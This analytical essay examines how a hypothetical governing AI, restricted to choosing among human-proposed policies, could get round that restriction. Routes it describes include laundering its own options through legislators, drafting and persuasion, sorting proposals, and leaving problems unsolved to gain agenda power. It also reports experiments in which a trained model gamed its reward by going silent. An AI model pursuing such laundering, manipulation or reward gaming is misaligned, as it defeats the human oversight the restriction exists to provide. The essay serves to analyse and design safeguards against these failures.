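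More data hardly helps, because simple things keep happening for the first time, so the amount of drift that is safe to allow grows extremely slowly as data accumulates. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets. For a model trained on proposals from before ChatGPT, a governing AI's first day in office would already be a simple event with no precedent.

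A quantilizer would not be immune either. If the model gives 1 percent probability to a policy that no human would propose, that 1 percent has the same effect as ε, and with q = 5% the quantilizer could choose the policy 20 percent of the time. This can contaminate a menu even if the archive contains no AI-written text.

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in an experiment with the language model Mixtral. One copy played a student, and another learned to play a teacher. A program rewarded the teacher according to how positive the student's replies sounded, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a budget of 20 nats per conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the program scored its empty replies as neutral, at 0.5. The teacher's first few silences used much of the budget, and later ones used very little. With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher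 also moved toward silence, but less consistently.

Few real teachers would answer a hesitant student with repeated silence, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 training conversations looked like that. The teacher stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral but probably moved more than 10 nats from the people whose text Mixtral learned from. When GPT-3.5 compared the transcripts, it rated the original Mixtral better than the 10-nat teacher about 85 percent of the time and better than the 20-nat teacher about 89 percent.

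The experiment supports only part of the theory. The proof concerns an idealised predictor that nobody could run, and Cohen and colleagues say that their models were too weak to show the full failure. The experiment also didn't confirm that a strategy can be simple because it maximises the score, since silence was simple for other reasons. A teacher who goes silent is also much less harmful than a catastrophic budget. The result is still a good reason not to assume that a better model of human proposers would make a safe menu.

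As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues suggest a more pessimistic model. It keeps several plausible accounts of how the humans behave and gives each action the lowest probability found in any of them. The AI can't take an action that has zero probability in even one account. Where the accounts differ, the AI sometimes asks a human for help instead of acting. In theory, this very probably restrains the AI at least as well as the real humans' behaviour would, and the requests for help become rarer over time. They had no practical way to build such a model, so they couldn't test it.

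For public policy, those requests would bring back the provenance problem. If the AI asked a legislator for a proposal on something new, the legislator would be in much the same position as Kolodin, who turned to ChatGPT when he got stuck on the definition of a deepfake.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes another cautious design, in which the optimising part of the AI loses control whenever a safety trigger fires. With a suitable setting, that part is never the first to take an action of any given simple kind. A governing AI built this way could not try a new kind of policy until somebody else had. But if a legislature had already passed a clause that a chatbot wrote and a member introduced under their own name, that clause could count as the precedent.

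## How could a governing AI get its own options sponsored by humans?

Laundering means passing an AI's own option through a human sponsor so that it counts as human-proposed, whether or not the sponsor knows. No governing AI exists, and nobody knows of a case in which any AI has done this to get around a restriction. But legislators already ask chatbots for bills, take up their ideas and read their summaries, so most of the channels a governing AI would need are in place. How easily it could launder its options depends mainly on how institutions divide the work of proposing and choosing.

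### What a proposer can win

Political scientists have good reasons to doubt that choosing gives more power than proposing. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled an official, such as a school superintendent, who draws up a budget and puts it to the local voters. The voters can only accept or reject it, and if they reject it, a fallback budget fixed by law applies.

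Suppose the budget can be anything from 0 to 100 and the fallback is 20. The superintendent wants 100. The median voter wants 50, and as many voters want more than that as want less. If voters mind a budget that is too high as much as one that is too low by the same amount, the median voter finds 80 no worse than 20, because each is 30 away from 50. Everyone who wants more than 50 prefers 80 to 20. The superintendent can therefore propose 80 and win.

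A worse fallback makes the proposer stronger. The superintendent could get only 60 with a fallback of 40, but all 100 with a fallback of zero. If the fallback is 50 or more, no increase passes. In Oregon, a school district's fallback depended on its 1916 spending plus 6 percent a year, so school boards in similar towns could have very different bargaining power.

The model assumes a single vote, full turnout and a proposer who knows what everyone wants, but real voters can reject a budget and wait for a better one. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* argues that even when voters plan ahead in this way, agenda setters keep more influence than theorists used to think under the range of procedures that parliaments actually use. It argues that the earlier conclusion, that planning ahead would greatly reduce an agenda setter's power, relied on one special type of agenda.

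The superintendent's voters can refuse her budget, and if the town let other people propose budgets too, somebody could beat hers by offering 50. Neither protection works when a governing AI chooses. Suppose its flawed score is highest at 100 and the human proposals run from 30 to 70. If the AI picks the highest-scoring proposal, it picks 70. If a single sponsor adds a proposal for 100, it picks 100, which is more than the superintendent could win from her voters. A rival proposal for 50 changes nothing, because the people who would prefer it aren't choosing.

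Under the human-proposed restriction, humans propose options and the AI chooses among them, so that each limits the other. If the AI also shaped the options, it would hold both the power to propose and the power to choose.

### Strategy, training or accident

A sufficiently capable AI might seek sponsors for its own options on purpose. It could work out that one sponsor is enough and look for a legislator who would like the proposal, much as a lobbyist does. Monique Priestley, the Vermont representative, raised a similar possibility about AI companies, telling McQue that they might shape the models legislators use for drafting to suit their own policy interests. She half expects chatbots to be evasive when she asks about the harm AI could do to children or businesses, but they have surprised her by supporting the view that AI is risky. This is only mildly reassuring, because a company or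 an AI that wanted influence would be unwise to start by slanting the answers a suspicious legislator checks.

Training could produce the same behaviour without any plan. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a program that recommends news and is rewarded for predicting what readers will click. It can increase its reward by getting better at prediction or by making its readers easier to predict. The developers want the first, but the reward is the same either way.

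Krueger and colleagues built a very small game to find out when a learning program picks up the unwanted habit of improving its own future conditions. In each round the program either cooperates or defects. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now but gains a full point in the next round. The training rewards it only for the current round, so it should always defect, and the simplest learning programs almost always did. The researchers then added a common training method that runs many copies of a program side by side and, at intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large groups of copies, the programs often learned to cooperate even though the reward was the same, because copies that had improved their own future conditions scored better and the method reproduced them. Another standard program kept cooperating in three of five runs even without this selection.

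A drafting assistant could develop in a similar way. Its developer might release several versions and keep the ones whose users get the most bills adopted, which would be a natural measure of a good product. If a governing AI decides which bills to adopt, this selection favours versions that steer legislators toward whatever that AI scores highly, even if nobody at the company intends or notices it.

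Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy. They moved the programs between copies of the game, so that a program which invested in the future would leave the benefit to its successor. This nearly eliminated the problem in most of the small tests but didn't work well in a simulated news service, and a legislature is much more complicated than either. But the programs were tiny, and the researchers had deliberately given the simulated news service a way to influence its readers. Their results show that selection can bring out such an incentive, but not how strong it would be in a real product. The silent AI teacher in Cohen and colleagues' experiment is a later example with a language model, because its silence changed the replies that determined its reward.

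A governing AI may also launder its options through legislators without intending to, because if it runs on the same model as their assistant, the two will share habits. If both tend to favor reporting requirements, for example, the assistant would fill the menu with proposals that include them, and the governing AI would then rank those proposals highly.

All three causes could produce the same menu, but they need different remedies. A wider choice of assistants reduces accidental uniformity, and developers can change what they select for. An AI with a plan is harder to stop, because if people block one route, it can try another.

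### Drafting on request

The most direct route is for a legislator to have the AI write a bill, as Rosário did with ChatGPT. The legislator knows that an AI wrote the text, but may not know whether the text favours a particular policy or has changed what she thinks.

An early experiment suggests that she could easily miss both. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant based on GPT-3, a now very outdated model, which suggested how to continue whenever they paused. About half of these people got an assistant that the researchers had secretly set to argue that social media is good for society, and the others got one secretly set to argue that it is bad.

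People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good as people who wrote alone. The critical assistant had an effect of the same size in the other direction. Opinions also shifted, though less. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of the people with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, against 35 percent of those who wrote alone.

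Convenience explains part of this, since people who finished quickly followed the assistant more. But participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences entirely themselves, and the effect was still clear among those who took four to six minutes. Only 30 percent of participants recognised that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced when it contradicted their views, and only 10 percent did when it agreed with them.

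A legislator has more at stake in a bill than a paid participant has in a social media post. She also tends to have firmer opinions, and Jakesch and colleagues chose a subject on which few people hold strong views. But most bills contain many provisions that even the sponsor has no settled opinion on.

The obvious safeguard is a drafting system independent of the governing AI, with a different developer, different training data and no access to the governing AI's scores. This would at least prevent the governing AI from writing the options it chooses among and passing them off as human proposals. The proposals would be no more human, though, because an AI would still draft them.

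Sponsors might undo much of that protection themselves, because they want their bills to succeed. The American company FiscalNote sells PolicyNote, which helps draft legislation and forecasts what will happen to bills. According to McQue, the company claims to have clients in all three branches of the US federal government. If a governing AI decided which bills became law, a forecast of a bill's success would estimate the governing AI's score for it. A legislator could ask for five drafts and introduce the one with the best forecast. Even if her drafting system had no connection to the governing AI, the public record of past decisions would be enough to train the forecaster.

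### Suggesting the idea

A chatbot can also supply the idea for a bill that humans then write. The sponsor may be wrong about whose idea it was, because people don't reliably remember where their ideas came from.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed 1,291 sessions from the social media experiment, sorting the text into 20 topics, such as mental health. Participants were more likely to write about a topic if the assistant had raised it, even after the researchers accounted for suggested text that participants had accepted. Part of this link may come from participants influencing the assistant, since it continued whatever they had begun to write.

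The researchers also ran 19 new sessions and interviewed each writer while replaying the session on a screen. One had meant to write mainly about the positive side of social media but accepted critical suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because "they weren't wrong". Another agreed with points that had not occurred to them before. Participants still felt in control because they could always reject or change the text. One writer tried to type fast enough that the assistant had no chance to interrupt.

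These assistants only finished people's sentences. A chatbot can also answer objections, and recent models do this very well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours at the researchers' expense, and could win £1,000. In a follow-up, 43 of them returned after two four-hour coaching sessions.

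| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion, in points | How much further the AI moved it |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The first column of figures is relative to people who chatted about a neutral subject.)

Forty-eight percent of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the groups of human persuaders. In another experiment, an AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

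The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did about as well as the coached debaters.

Members of the public are easier to persuade than legislators, who have advisers and must consider their party's line and their voters. The AI was also instructed to persuade, unlike an ordinary drafting assistant. But knowing about the issue protected people only modestly. The AI's lead over human persuaders fell from 7.0 points among less informed people to 5.4 among better informed ones.

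Barring the governing AI from advising sponsors would remove a real source of influence. If a milder rule allowed advice only in short messages at human speed, the AI would still be as persuasive to legislators as a coached champion debater.

The full bar is hard to maintain. If people are to check a governing AI's decisions, it has to explain them, and every explanation contains advice. If it says it rejected a plan for bus routes because the plan ignores people who work at night, next year's plans will probably include night buses. Even without explanations, sponsors would learn from its decisions which kinds of proposal succeed.

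That influence can be healthy, and human committees have the same effect on applicants for funding. Over ten years, though, it could shift the whole range of human proposals toward the governing AI's preferences, even if every sponsor could truthfully say that no AI had advised her. The base distribution would then no longer reflect what people propose when left to themselves.

### Filling in what the sponsor left open

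Rosário knew what rule he wanted but had not thought about a deadline, and ChatGPT supplied one. In cases like this, sponsors know about the parts they thought of themselves, but they learn about the rest only if they read the bill carefully. A governing AI that supplied the missing details could get its preferences into bills one clause at a time, while the sponsors sincerely regarded those bills as their own.

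People set a low bar for accepting text that an AI suggests. One writer whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed thought of suggestions as "more like a default". Another kept suggestions because they "didn't contradict" anything he was going to say. If a sponsor hasn't decided on a detail, the AI's suggestion for it can't contradict her, so it will always meet that standard.

People often change an answer they have already given when an AI disagrees with it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants looked at groups of 12 faces, decided whether each group was more sad or more happy, and then saw the answer of a deliberately biased AI. They changed their answer about 33 percent of the time when the AI disagreed with them and 0.3 percent of the time when it agreed. Judging faces is very different from writing a law, but a sponsor who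 never thought about a deadline lacks even the initial answer that the participants had to defend.

Legislators can ask a chatbot to review the bill, as Priestley does with particular provisions she is thinking of changing. She warns that chatbots tend to validate their users' opinions, and that legislators are usually trying to build a case for something they already want to pass.

A better check would be to make sponsors defend their proposals in person, without AI-written notes or a device. A committee could go through a bill with its sponsor and ask why each provision is there. In Porto Alegre, such a committee would have learned that no human had a reason for the 30-day deadline.

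Questioning sponsors may take less time than expected. Half an hour on each of the 10,564 US House bills from 2023 and 2024 comes to 5,282 hours, or about 33 eight-hour days for each of 20 committees over two years. Most long bills would need more than half an hour, but committees could save time by questioning only the sponsors whose bills had a chance of adoption.

The weakness is that a sponsor can prepare. In the persuasion study, a coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards, the debaters made 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation, though they didn't become significantly more persuasive. A sponsor who spent an evening rehearsing with an AI could arrive with good facts about every provision, including those the AI had added.

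She would also understand her bill better, which is valuable in itself. Asking a sponsor to defend her proposal without help is a good way to test whether she understands and endorses it, but it doesn't reliably show whether a human thought of it. It also favours confident speakers, who don't always have the best proposals.

### Giving many sponsors the same proposal

A hundred legislators who consult the same assistant about housing may all receive versions of the same plan. Each sponsor knows only about her own conversation, and a governing AI that treats frequent proposals as ordinary would count the hundred proposals as separate judgements.

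The natural safeguard is for legislators to use assistants from several independent developers. This helps only if different models give different answers, and researchers disagree about how often they do.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) made the strongest case that different models give similar answers. It reported that when 25 models were each asked 50 times for a metaphor about time, the answers formed just two main groups, describing time as a river or a weaver. Across a range of open-ended questions, the 50 most similar answers to each question came from about eight different models on average.

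In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models and disputed much of this. They found one very popular metaphor and a long list of rare ones. Time was a river in 80.5 percent of the answers and a weaver in 13.6 percent. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried, so it was a favourable example for the original claim.

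Their more important objection is that the original study used answers to unrelated questions as its contrast. The study counted two answers as alike if their similarity passed a threshold, but two answers to the same question will share a subject and much of their vocabulary even when they express different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared such pairs, between 20 and 32 percent passed the threshold. The pairs in the original study still passed it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. It is hard to judge how much of that effect is specific to AI, because the original study included no human answers.

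*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared models with humans on policy questions. It gave models from five developers the questions from 195 New York Times debates, for each of which the newspaper had invited several people to write short essays. Within a debate, 65.3 percent of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 percent of the models'. In a debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended maintaining basic hygiene but no longer pursuing total sterility. Only two of the nine human writers argued along those lines.

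The gap is probably smaller among legislators. A newspaper that organises a debate has reason to invite people who disagree, while members of a party often support the same policies and copy each other's bills. The study also reduced each model's many answers to one representative argument before comparing the models, which removed some of the variety. But the same pattern appeared in longer essays from another publication, and in supporting arguments as well as main ones.

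Users can get more variety by asking for it. When Kim and colleagues told the models to make their answers as different as possible, a typical model produced about half of the distinct arguments the human writers had made, and all five models together produced 74 percent. Together they produced nearly every argument several humans had made, but only 68 percent of those a single person had made. Those single-person arguments may matter a great deal for a governing AI's menu, because nobody else will supply them. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports a similar limit for inventing things. Better prompts produced more novel individual ideas, but the ideas from different companies' models still resembled one another.

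Switching to another developer's model helps somewhat. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) measured how similar answers were, with identical answers scoring 1. Repeated answers from one model averaged 0.857, and answers from different models averaged 0.750. Answers from different models were still more alike than answers from different people in every language tested except Basque, possibly because the models learn from much the same material. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points to large collections of web text, such as Common Crawl, that many developers may share.

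Five independent assistants are therefore better than one but much less varied than five people. A legislature could also group proposals that say nearly the same thing and put each group on the menu once, so that a hundred copies aren't mistaken for a hundred separate judgements or given more weight than one. But the proposal would still be on the menu, and a governing AI that simply takes the highest-scoring option could choose it even if it appeared only once.

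### Deciding which human proposals anyone sees

An AI can influence which proposals people consider without adding any of its own. If citizens and legislators submit 50,000 proposals, somebody has to sort them, merge the duplicates and write summaries, and a language model would be the cheapest way to do it. People will probably never read a proposal that the model ranks 40,000th.

The sponsor of that proposal knows only that the governing AI chose something else. She may have had the idea herself, written every word and defended it well, so none of the checks on sponsors would reveal the problem. The remaining proposals may all come from humans too, even though an AI decided which ones remained.

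Some of this filtering already happens on a small scale, for example when Kansas lawmakers use chatbot summaries before a vote. Priestley uses AI to reduce her own long bills to a few sentences for colleagues whose support she wants. Anyone who cares to can still read the full bills, but with 50,000 proposals, the summary may be all that anybody reads.

A governing AI that always takes the highest-scoring proposal would gain little by hiding low-scoring ones, since it would never choose them. But hiding them would make its choice look better, because critics couldn't point to a good proposal it had passed over. With a quantilizer, hiding proposals directly changes the odds of which one is chosen. If ten AI-originated proposals score highest on a menu of 1,000, removing half of the others raises their share of the top 5 percent from 20 to 40 percent.

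The bar on advising sponsors doesn't cover sorting, which starts after the sponsors have finished. Legislators could extend the rule and give the sorting to an independent system, but they would then run into the similarity problem again. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports the pattern in its title and warns against substituting several models for a group of people: "A population simulated from several models is not several populations." It also mentions an experiment by Rath, Resnick and Savage in which different people selected different sentences from a text, and the same people made different selections later. With enough human readers, an unusual proposal has some chance of appealing to at least one, whereas models that agree with each other may all rank it 40,000th.

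Their rankings could also favour AI-written proposals. Kim and colleagues found that the human-preference evaluators in their study favoured common arguments and preferred the language models' essays to the human ones. A sorting system with the same tendencies would rank unusual human proposals lower both for being unusual and for being human-written.

The best protection is probably to have people read a random sample of the proposals the system rejected. If 100 of 1,000 rejections were wrong, a sample of 50 would include about five of them, and readers would have a fair chance of noticing a pattern. But if the system had wrongly rejected a single important proposal, a sample of that size would miss it 95 percent of the time.

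### A separate list for the AI's proposals

The restriction itself creates some of the pressure toward laundering, because there is no honest way under it to put a good policy on the menu if only an AI has thought of it. Legislators could provide an honest way by letting the governing AI publish its proposals on a separate, openly labelled list.

They would have to decide who may choose from that list. If the governing AI may, the restriction has no effect. If nobody may, sponsors can still use the list for ideas, and a legislator who copies an item from it turns the AI's option into a human proposal. Anybody could at least compare her bill with the list and see that she had copied it.

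A more promising arrangement is for the AI to choose from the human list while humans vote on the AI's list, so that neither side chooses among its own proposals. But Romer and Rosenthal's model suggests a serious problem. As the only proposer on its own list, the AI would be in the superintendent's position. It could also change the fallback through its choices from the human list, which the superintendent can't do because the law fixes the fallback in the model.

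Suppose the median voter wants a budget of 50, the current budget is 20, and human proposals could raise it to 45. If the governing AI adopts one of them, it can later win a budget of at most 55 with an option from its own list. If it leaves the budget at 20, it can win 80. The AI would do better to leave the problem unsolved until people were ready to accept its own solution. Training that rewarded the final outcome could favour this behaviour even if the AI didn't plan it.

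Legislators could prevent it by letting anyone amend the AI's proposals or propose rivals. Competition does work on this list because humans are choosing, so a rival proposal for 50 would beat the AI's proposal for 80. Legislators would also be wise to have a human present the AI's proposals, because AI systems argue so well.

None of this helps with a proposal that never reaches the open list. A legislator who got her bill from a chatbot would have to decide which list to use, and might keep quiet about the chatbot for the same reason Rosário did. An AI with a plan could put proposals that people would accept from an AI on the open list and seek human sponsors for the rest.

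## What do disclosure rules require, and what would they have revealed?

Rosário didn't disclose that he had used ChatGPT because he expected his colleagues to reject the bill if they knew, and no rule required him to tell them. Requiring sponsors to disclose AI drafting is the obvious remedy, but most existing and proposed disclosure rules apply to specific acts, such as giving a speech or publishing an article, and don't clearly cover bills.

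### Speeches in New York

The most severe proposal is the New York State Senate's *Compulsory artificial narrative disclosure for official rhetoric (CANDOR) act* (2026), which Senator Stephen Chan introduced on 9 September. It would apply to any state legislator who speaks, reads a statement or enters comments into the official record, if AI drafted any part of the remarks. Before starting, the legislator would have to announce roughly what percentage of the text came from AI, then add that the words are "not the product of my own organic intellect, independent thought, or cognitive labor".

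A member who skipped the announcement would face an immediate point of order, a formal objection that somebody is breaking the rules. Her remarks in the record would also permanently carry a warning about a "High Probability of Automated Plagiarism". The bill has no procedure for establishing that AI wrote an unlabelled speech, so a member could apparently get the warning because a colleague found her style suspicious.

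The bill defines AI so broadly that it may include software that suggests the next few words of a sentence. A member who accepted one such suggestion might have to declare 1 percent AI use and then falsely tell the chamber that her speech was not the product of independent thought.

The act's main weakness in addressing the provenance problem is that it covers remarks but not bills. A member could introduce a bill written entirely by ChatGPT without having to disclose that, as long as she wrote her own speech about it. Fanning (2026), in *Did AI write that speech?*, reported that "countless" New York lawmakers use AI to draft floor speeches. That isn't a measurement, but such use may explain why the act's sponsors started with speeches.

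The act is still a proposal. The Assembly's version, *Assembly Bill A11684* (New York State Senate, 2026), went to the Committee on Governmental Operations on 2 September, and Chan's version was due to go to the Senate's Rules Committee a week later. Both belong to the 2025–2026 session, so they will lapse at the end of the year unless the legislature passes them first.

### Permission to draft, with no duty to tell

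The US House has rules about how staff may use AI, but they don't require anyone to disclose it. Under its guidance, staff may use AI to draft a bill but not to finalise one. They also may not put constituents' information into a chatbot, make deepfakes or let AI make personnel decisions. In theory, anyone who breaks these rules can lose access to the tools, lose their job, or face a fine or prison.

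Nobody interviewed for the Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer knew of any case of discipline. The House relies mainly on staff to report their colleagues or themselves, and most of the staff interviewed didn't know the rules. Luna's office broke no rule when it pasted Claude's words into the summary of her amendment.

The ban on finalising a bill with AI may not guarantee human review. *Fluência sem compreensão* (Silva, 2026) notes that an office with a finished text can now ask the House's drafting lawyers to put it into the proper legislative form without any legal analysis. Offices have used this service for more than 200 bills and resolutions.

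The service makes sense for a text that specialists have already checked. For a long time, a finished text was fairly good evidence that a specialist had checked it, but now a chatbot can produce one in a minute. If an office sent a chatbot's draft through the service, a human lawyer would handle it last, as the guidance requires, but might never consider what the bill does. As reported, the guidance doesn't require the office to tell the lawyer where the draft came from.

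Kansas has no guidelines on legislators' use of chatbots, so legislators don't have to follow the advice of Altaf Uddin, the legislature's chief information technology officer. He told KMUW that AI should not be used to draft bills or amendments for the foreseeable future, because adding or dropping one "not" can change what a bill means.

### Labels that parliaments recommend

The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an organisation of national parliaments, published guidelines on AI in December 2024 that do extend to bills (IPU 2024). In the part on transparency, *Ethical principles*, the IPU advises parliaments to label AI-assisted documents with the tool and version used. The guidelines are not binding, and a member who ignores them faces no penalty.

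Recording the chatbot's version is a good idea. Suppose researchers discover in 2028 that one version often put a defective definition into housing bills. A legislature with the versions on file could find the affected bills in an afternoon, while one without them would have to reread every housing bill from the period.

But the label would be the same whether ChatGPT had corrected a bill's spelling or invented its policy. Members of the public would have reason to ask whether a human had thought of the policy, but they couldn't find out from the label.

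The IPU lists guidance from the parliaments of Canada, Italy and the United Kingdom and from the European Parliament, some for staff and some for members. Suvanto and colleagues cite a UK government framework under which government employees should "clearly signpost" AI-generated content and label it where possible. These employees presumably help write ministers' statements to Parliament. Suvanto and colleagues found no disclosure in any of the UK or Swedish texts they searched, so advice alone doesn't seem to produce many labels.

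### Bill text in Brazil and the European Parliament

According to Silva, who advises Brazil's Senate but writes in a personal capacity, no legislature in Brazil requires members to declare AI use in their bills. These legislatures include Congress, the 27 state-level assemblies and more than 5,500 municipal councils. In December 2024, the Senate passed a general AI bill that would impose duties of transparency and human supervision on companies and public bodies, but it would not regulate how legislators prepare their own proposals.

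A February 2025 rule from Brazil's National Council of Justice lets judges use AI to draft rulings, according to Itabira Online, provided that the judge interprets, checks and revises the draft and remains fully responsible for the decision. A councillor would not need to check an AI-drafted law on stolen water meters in this way, even though the law would cover all such thefts and a ruling might concern only one.

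On 27 February 2023, a member of the state assembly of Santa Catarina, in Brazil, filed a bill on publishing the state's medicine stocks every month. The first draft came from the same kind of tool that Rosário used a few months later, and the member volunteered this in the speech introducing the bill. Legal staff in the member's office had already reviewed and changed the text. Silva presents the case as a model of good practice and contrasts it with Porto Alegre, but knows both cases partly from newspaper reports and admits that two cases can only illustrate the point.

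Silva proposes that every sponsor declare AI use in the justification of a bill or amendment, and that the legislature store the declaration in a searchable form. The declaration would distinguish using AI to write the legal text from using it to do research, correct spelling or write the justification. The legislature would also have to publish a list of the AI systems it uses. The governing boards of Brazil's legislatures could introduce these rules without a new law, though Silva thinks they should later make them permanent.

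This is the best of the proposals for bills because it separates the uses of AI that can change a law from those that mostly can't. It still has two weaknesses. Silva sees no need for AI detectors, which are unreliable anyway, because Rosário was open about using ChatGPT and even took credit for it. But Rosário disclosed this only after the mayor had signed the ordinance, which suggests that some sponsors will wait until disclosure can no longer hurt them.

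The second weakness is a conflict between two of Silva's measures. Silva promises that a declaration will not put a bill on a separate track, but another of the proposals would have technical staff review a bill before it reaches a committee if its sponsor has declared that AI wrote the legal text or made substantive choices. A sponsor in a hurry could avoid the review by declaring nothing. Also reviewing a random sample of all bills would reduce this temptation, because a bill with no declaration could still be reviewed.

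The European Parliament doesn't require disclosure either. Silva cites a Politico report from July 2026 that about 2,100 of the Parliament's staff, roughly a fifth, regularly used general-purpose chatbots to draft amendments, speeches and questions. The Parliament responded by building an internal platform with controlled access to commercial models. This should help keep confidential drafts off outside servers, but it won't show which amendments a model wrote. People who asked for binding guidelines were told that the Parliament would first have to change its rules of procedure.

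### Would a sponsor's signature be enough in the EU?

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who uses AI professionally to generate or alter a text to disclose this if the text is published to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood confirms. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for a company, 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

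The European Commission (2026) issued guidelines on the article on 20 July. They interpret public interest broadly, to include politics, public services and the administration of justice. They count a text as published if a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read it. A bill on a parliament's website therefore passes both tests.

It is less clear that a bill is meant to inform the public. Its legal text proposes a rule, while the explanatory statement that usually comes with it presents facts and arguments. The Commission's examples of texts that need a label include an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision, but no bill. For now, the explanatory statement seems the part of a bill most likely to need a label.

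Even then, the sponsor could rely on an exception if a human had reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and if a person or organisation held editorial responsibility for publishing it.

A sponsor's signature may help meet the second condition, because the Commission wants the public to be able to find out who is responsible and the sponsor's name is visible on the bill. But the condition concerns legal responsibility for publication, which for an official document may lie with the parliament rather than the sponsor.

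For the first condition, the European Commission requires someone with relevant knowledge to deliberately examine the substance of the text and check its facts. Correcting the grammar, quickly approving the text or having another AI review it doesn't count. If somebody uses AI to change the substance after the human review, the exception no longer applies. A member who signs a chatbot's text without reading it would therefore still have to label it.

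If Article 50(4) had covered the Porto Alegre bill, the text that Rosário's office filed on 7 June 2023 would hardly have qualified for the exception, because nobody had noticed that the justification stopped mid-sentence. On 23 June the council's drafting section reported that it had revised the draft, corrected its spelling and adapted it to good legislative technique, according to the Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre. That is mostly the kind of formal check the Commission excludes, although the drafters did change some of the substance.

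The committees and the full council then considered the policy and could have rejected it. Their review looks much more like editorial control, even if no councillor knew whether the water department's crews could meet the 30-day deadline. So the bill might have needed a label when Rosário filed it but not when the council published the ordinance, although the deadline and the waiver came from ChatGPT in both versions.

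The exception makes good sense for a newspaper, whose readers mainly want to know that somebody competent has checked an article and will answer for mistakes. It suits the human-proposed restriction poorly, because that restriction depends on where a policy came from. An AI could think of a policy and write every clause, and one careful human review would remove the duty to disclose this. The absence of a label therefore doesn't show whether a human wrote a text or only reviewed it.

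### Older labels for borrowed proposals

Legislatures had ways to mark borrowed proposals long before chatbots. In the US Congress, a member who introduces a bill for somebody else, such as the president or a federal agency, can have "by request" printed with her name, so colleagues know that the bill is not her own and that she may not support it. The label doesn't have to identify who made the request.

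The New York State Assembly can be more specific about who is behind a bill. The heading of A11684, a bill about AI disclosure, names the Committee on Rules as the formal sponsor and adds "at request of M. of A. Pirozzolo", meaning Assembly member Sam Pirozzolo. The disclosure required by the bill wouldn't tell readers who was behind legislation that ChatGPT had drafted.

Some European rules make lobbyists' contributions visible. Since 2024, German federal ministries have had to state in the explanatory memorandum of a bill to what extent lobbyists contributed substantially to its content. In the European Parliament, the member who steers a proposal through committee must attach a list of the people and organisations that gave her input on it.

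These rules have gaps. The German rule applies to the government's bills but not to those that members introduce, and both rules depend on honest reporting. They also cover only people and organisations, so if a lobbyist sent a ministry a clause that a chatbot had written, an accurate entry would name the lobbyist but not the chatbot.

Still, they show that a legislature can record outside help without insulting the sponsor. The useful information is who contributed and, ideally, which provisions they contributed to. The record doesn't have to state what percentage of a bill came from the car industry, or how much of the thinking was the minister's. A record of AI drafting could follow the same pattern.

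### The case against disclosure

The most serious objection to disclosure is that it penalises honest people. *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports thirteen experiments on disclosing the use of AI for work. Participants consistently had less trust in people and organisations that disclosed AI use than in those that disclosed nothing, and it made no difference whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The experiments dealt with people such as professors, managers and analysts, so the penalty for legislators could differ.

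Schilke and Reimann also found that trust fell further when somebody else exposed the use of AI. This is a reason to be honest only for people who think they may get caught. If a sponsor would lose 10 votes by disclosing and 30 by being exposed, silence loses her fewer votes on average unless the chance of exposure is greater than one in three. None of the known cases came to light through the style or substance of the text, so the chance is probably much lower for a careful office, and Rosário's calculation was probably right.

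Under the human-proposed restriction, honesty would cost even more. A sponsor who admitted that an AI had thought of her proposal would disqualify it.

The best reply is to ask every sponsor the same question. If every bill has a line about AI that its sponsor must fill in, even if only with "none", a truthful entry no longer singles anyone out for choosing to confess. Rosário would also have had to lie to his colleagues in writing to keep his secret. Some sponsors would do that, though surely fewer than now stay silent.

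Critics also object, rightly, that the percentage the CANDOR Act requires can be calculated in several reasonable ways. The draft that Rosário's office filed on 7 June was 100 percent AI text. The figure for the final ordinance would be lower and would depend on how one counts sentences that the drafters only partly reworded.

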